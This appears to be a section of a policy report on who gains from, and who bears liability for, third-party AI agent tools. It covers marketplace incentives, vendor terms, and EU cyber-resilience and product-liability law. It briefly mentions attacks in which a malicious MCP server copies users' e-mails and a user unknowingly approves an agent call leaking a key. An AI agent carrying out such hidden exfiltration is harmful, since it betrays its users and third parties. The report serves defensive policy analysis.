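### Who gains from agent tools

The companies and people involved with agents also have reasons to prefer many tools and few approval prompts. The table lists incentives inferred from how each of them benefits, since nobody seems to have measured these incentives.

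| Who | Gain from many tools and few prompts | Likely loss from a harmful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Agent maker | A more useful product that works longer without stopping, which can mean more paid use | Reputation |
| Marketplace | A bigger catalogue and less to spend on review | Reputation |
| Tool author | More users, and often customers for a paid service | Little, if nobody can trace the author |
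| Employer | More work from each employee | Company data, customers' claims and fines |
| User | Less effort | Files, money and control of accounts |

Marketplaces have often put growth ahead of review. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) describes an earlier study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. That study found that vetting was weak and that developers could change what a skill did after Amazon had approved it. Browser extension stores have had similar trouble with rule-breaking extensions that resembled ones reviewers had already examined.

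Server authors also save effort, because a server that accepts any connection is easier to set up than one that checks who is connecting. This may be why Kraishan found so many permissive settings.

A tool can also harm people who don't use it. When postmark-mcp copied e-mails to its author, the people who had written to its users or received mail from them lost their privacy too. Like a website's visitors, they had never chosen the code that put them at risk.

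### Who is responsible for a stranger's tool

Vendors generally leave responsibility with the user. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code has told users that they connect third-party MCP servers at their own risk. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 say that OpenAI is not responsible for other companies' services, which have their own terms. For customers outside Europe, those terms of use also limit OpenAI's liability to the greater of $100 or what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone who pays $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, however much a harmful tool had cost them.

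*SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, found that marketplaces rarely have a clear way to decide who is responsible when a stranger's skill causes harm. They also lack credible certification that would reward reliable authors.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a standard idea from the economics of accidents, that the party that can reduce a risk most cheaply should be liable for it. If several parties can each reduce the risk, any party the law doesn't hold liable will do too little to reduce it. The paper argues that no country has yet deliberately divided this liability for agents. The person who approves an agent's last step may be liable, while the designer of the part that caused the mistake is not.

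A contract between an agent maker and its customer also does nothing for an outsider, such as someone whose e-mail a tool has stolen.

*Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that the agent's provider be responsible for actions beyond what the user authorised and for failing to keep required logs, and that the account holder be responsible for knowingly overriding required warnings. This seems fair if the warnings are informative, but a company could show a vague prompt before every action and treat each click as the user's acceptance of the risk. In Invariant Labs' experiment with Cursor, the user approved a call without being able to see that it contained a stolen key. A fair rule would therefore have to take into account what the prompt showed.

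Making model providers liable might not cost them much. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that a liable provider could easily pass the cost on to the businesses that use its model. If those businesses could switch to a competitor, though, a provider with fewer accidents could charge less, so liability would still reward safety.

According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), there is no established legal doctrine for failures of autonomous agents. The paper describes two legal routes that scholars have suggested. One treats a badly designed agent as a defective product, and the other makes its developer give up profits earned unjustly at other people's expense.

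### Why bearing the risk does not make users careful

An agent's user has more to lose than a web developer, and so more reason to be careful, but care helps only if the user can recognise a safe tool. The usual signs are not much use. Besides stars, Kraishan looked at recent work on a server and at its licence, and found that they were weak guides to its security, or no guide at all. Larger and older projects had more security findings, but avoiding those would mostly leave a user with small, new servers such as postmark-mcp.

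Economists illustrate this problem with the used-car market. If buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, they won't pay extra for a good one, so sellers have little reason to offer it. Similarly, an author who spends a week securing a server gets no more users than one who spends the week adding features, and probably fewer.

Users also save time immediately by skipping a check, and most will never be attacked. Those who are may not find out. An employee who installs a tool at work risks the company's data more than their own. The risk of personal harm therefore gives users less reason to be careful than it first appears.

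### Defaults that agent makers have set

Browser makers could change the behaviour of millions of sites because nearly every visitor used one of a few browsers. A few companies also make the most widely used agents, so they could require safer tools. So far they have done this only in part. Clients must ask before a one-click install, and Claude Code leaves automatic updates off for third-party marketplaces. Sandboxes, fresh approval for changed tools and Copilot's plugin-only setting are still optional.

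Some of the organisations that rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's reports said the protection belonged elsewhere. A browser maker could less easily say this about an unencrypted page, because the browser was clearly the program that opened it.

An agent maker that acts alone may also lose users. If its agent refuses every tool without a recorded hash while competitors accept them, its agent will seem broken. Chrome, Firefox and Safari reduced this problem for HTTPS by moving in the same direction. Agent makers could do the same through the plugin format that some of them already share, but that format does not yet require a hash.

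The history of HTTPS also suggests when agents could start asking users about unpinned tools. Google waited until unencrypted sites were rare before it made Chrome ask about each one. If an agent asked about every unpinned tool today, people might see so many prompts that they stopped reading them. The agent could label these tools at first, while registries made pinning automatic, and switch to prompts once few unpinned tools were left.

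The easiest step may be to change the examples that people copy. The sample configuration entry in the Model Context Protocol guide has no version number. If users copy these entries as developers copied script tags, an exact version in the example would pin the server for many people who have never heard of pinning. They would also need a reminder to update the version.

### How far the law applies

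Data protection law probably already applies to employers whose agents leak customers' data. Ticketmaster could not blame Inbenta for the chat script, and by the same reasoning a European company could not simply blame the author of a tool. This gives companies a reason to control what their staff install. The law does less for people who use agents at home, since it largely exempts purely personal activities.

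The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers the makers of software and connected devices. From December 2027 they must design their products securely and provide security updates, usually for at least five years. Since September 2026 they have had to report flaws that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The largest fines are €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

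Whether the act applies to the author of an agent tool depends mainly on how the author supplies it and whether it is part of a business:

- A company that sells a plugin, or gives away a local server to attract customers to a paid service, is probably covered.
- A volunteer who publishes open-source code without earning money from it is not. This may exempt many MCP servers.
- The operator of a remote server is probably covered only if the server is a necessary part of a product that the same company supplies. Other EU rules apply to some online services.
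- An agent maker must take care over the components it builds into its product. A plugin that the user adds later is probably not one of those.

The act may therefore improve tools from established companies, which account for most of the downloads in Stein's figures. It will not deter someone like postmark-mcp's developer, who was already breaking the law and whom investigators would first have to identify.

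A second EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product and applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. It exempts open-source software supplied outside a business. It lets people claim compensation for injury, damaged property and the destruction or corruption of personal files. But the attacks on agents described so far mostly copied data and left the original in place, which does not count as destruction or corruption.
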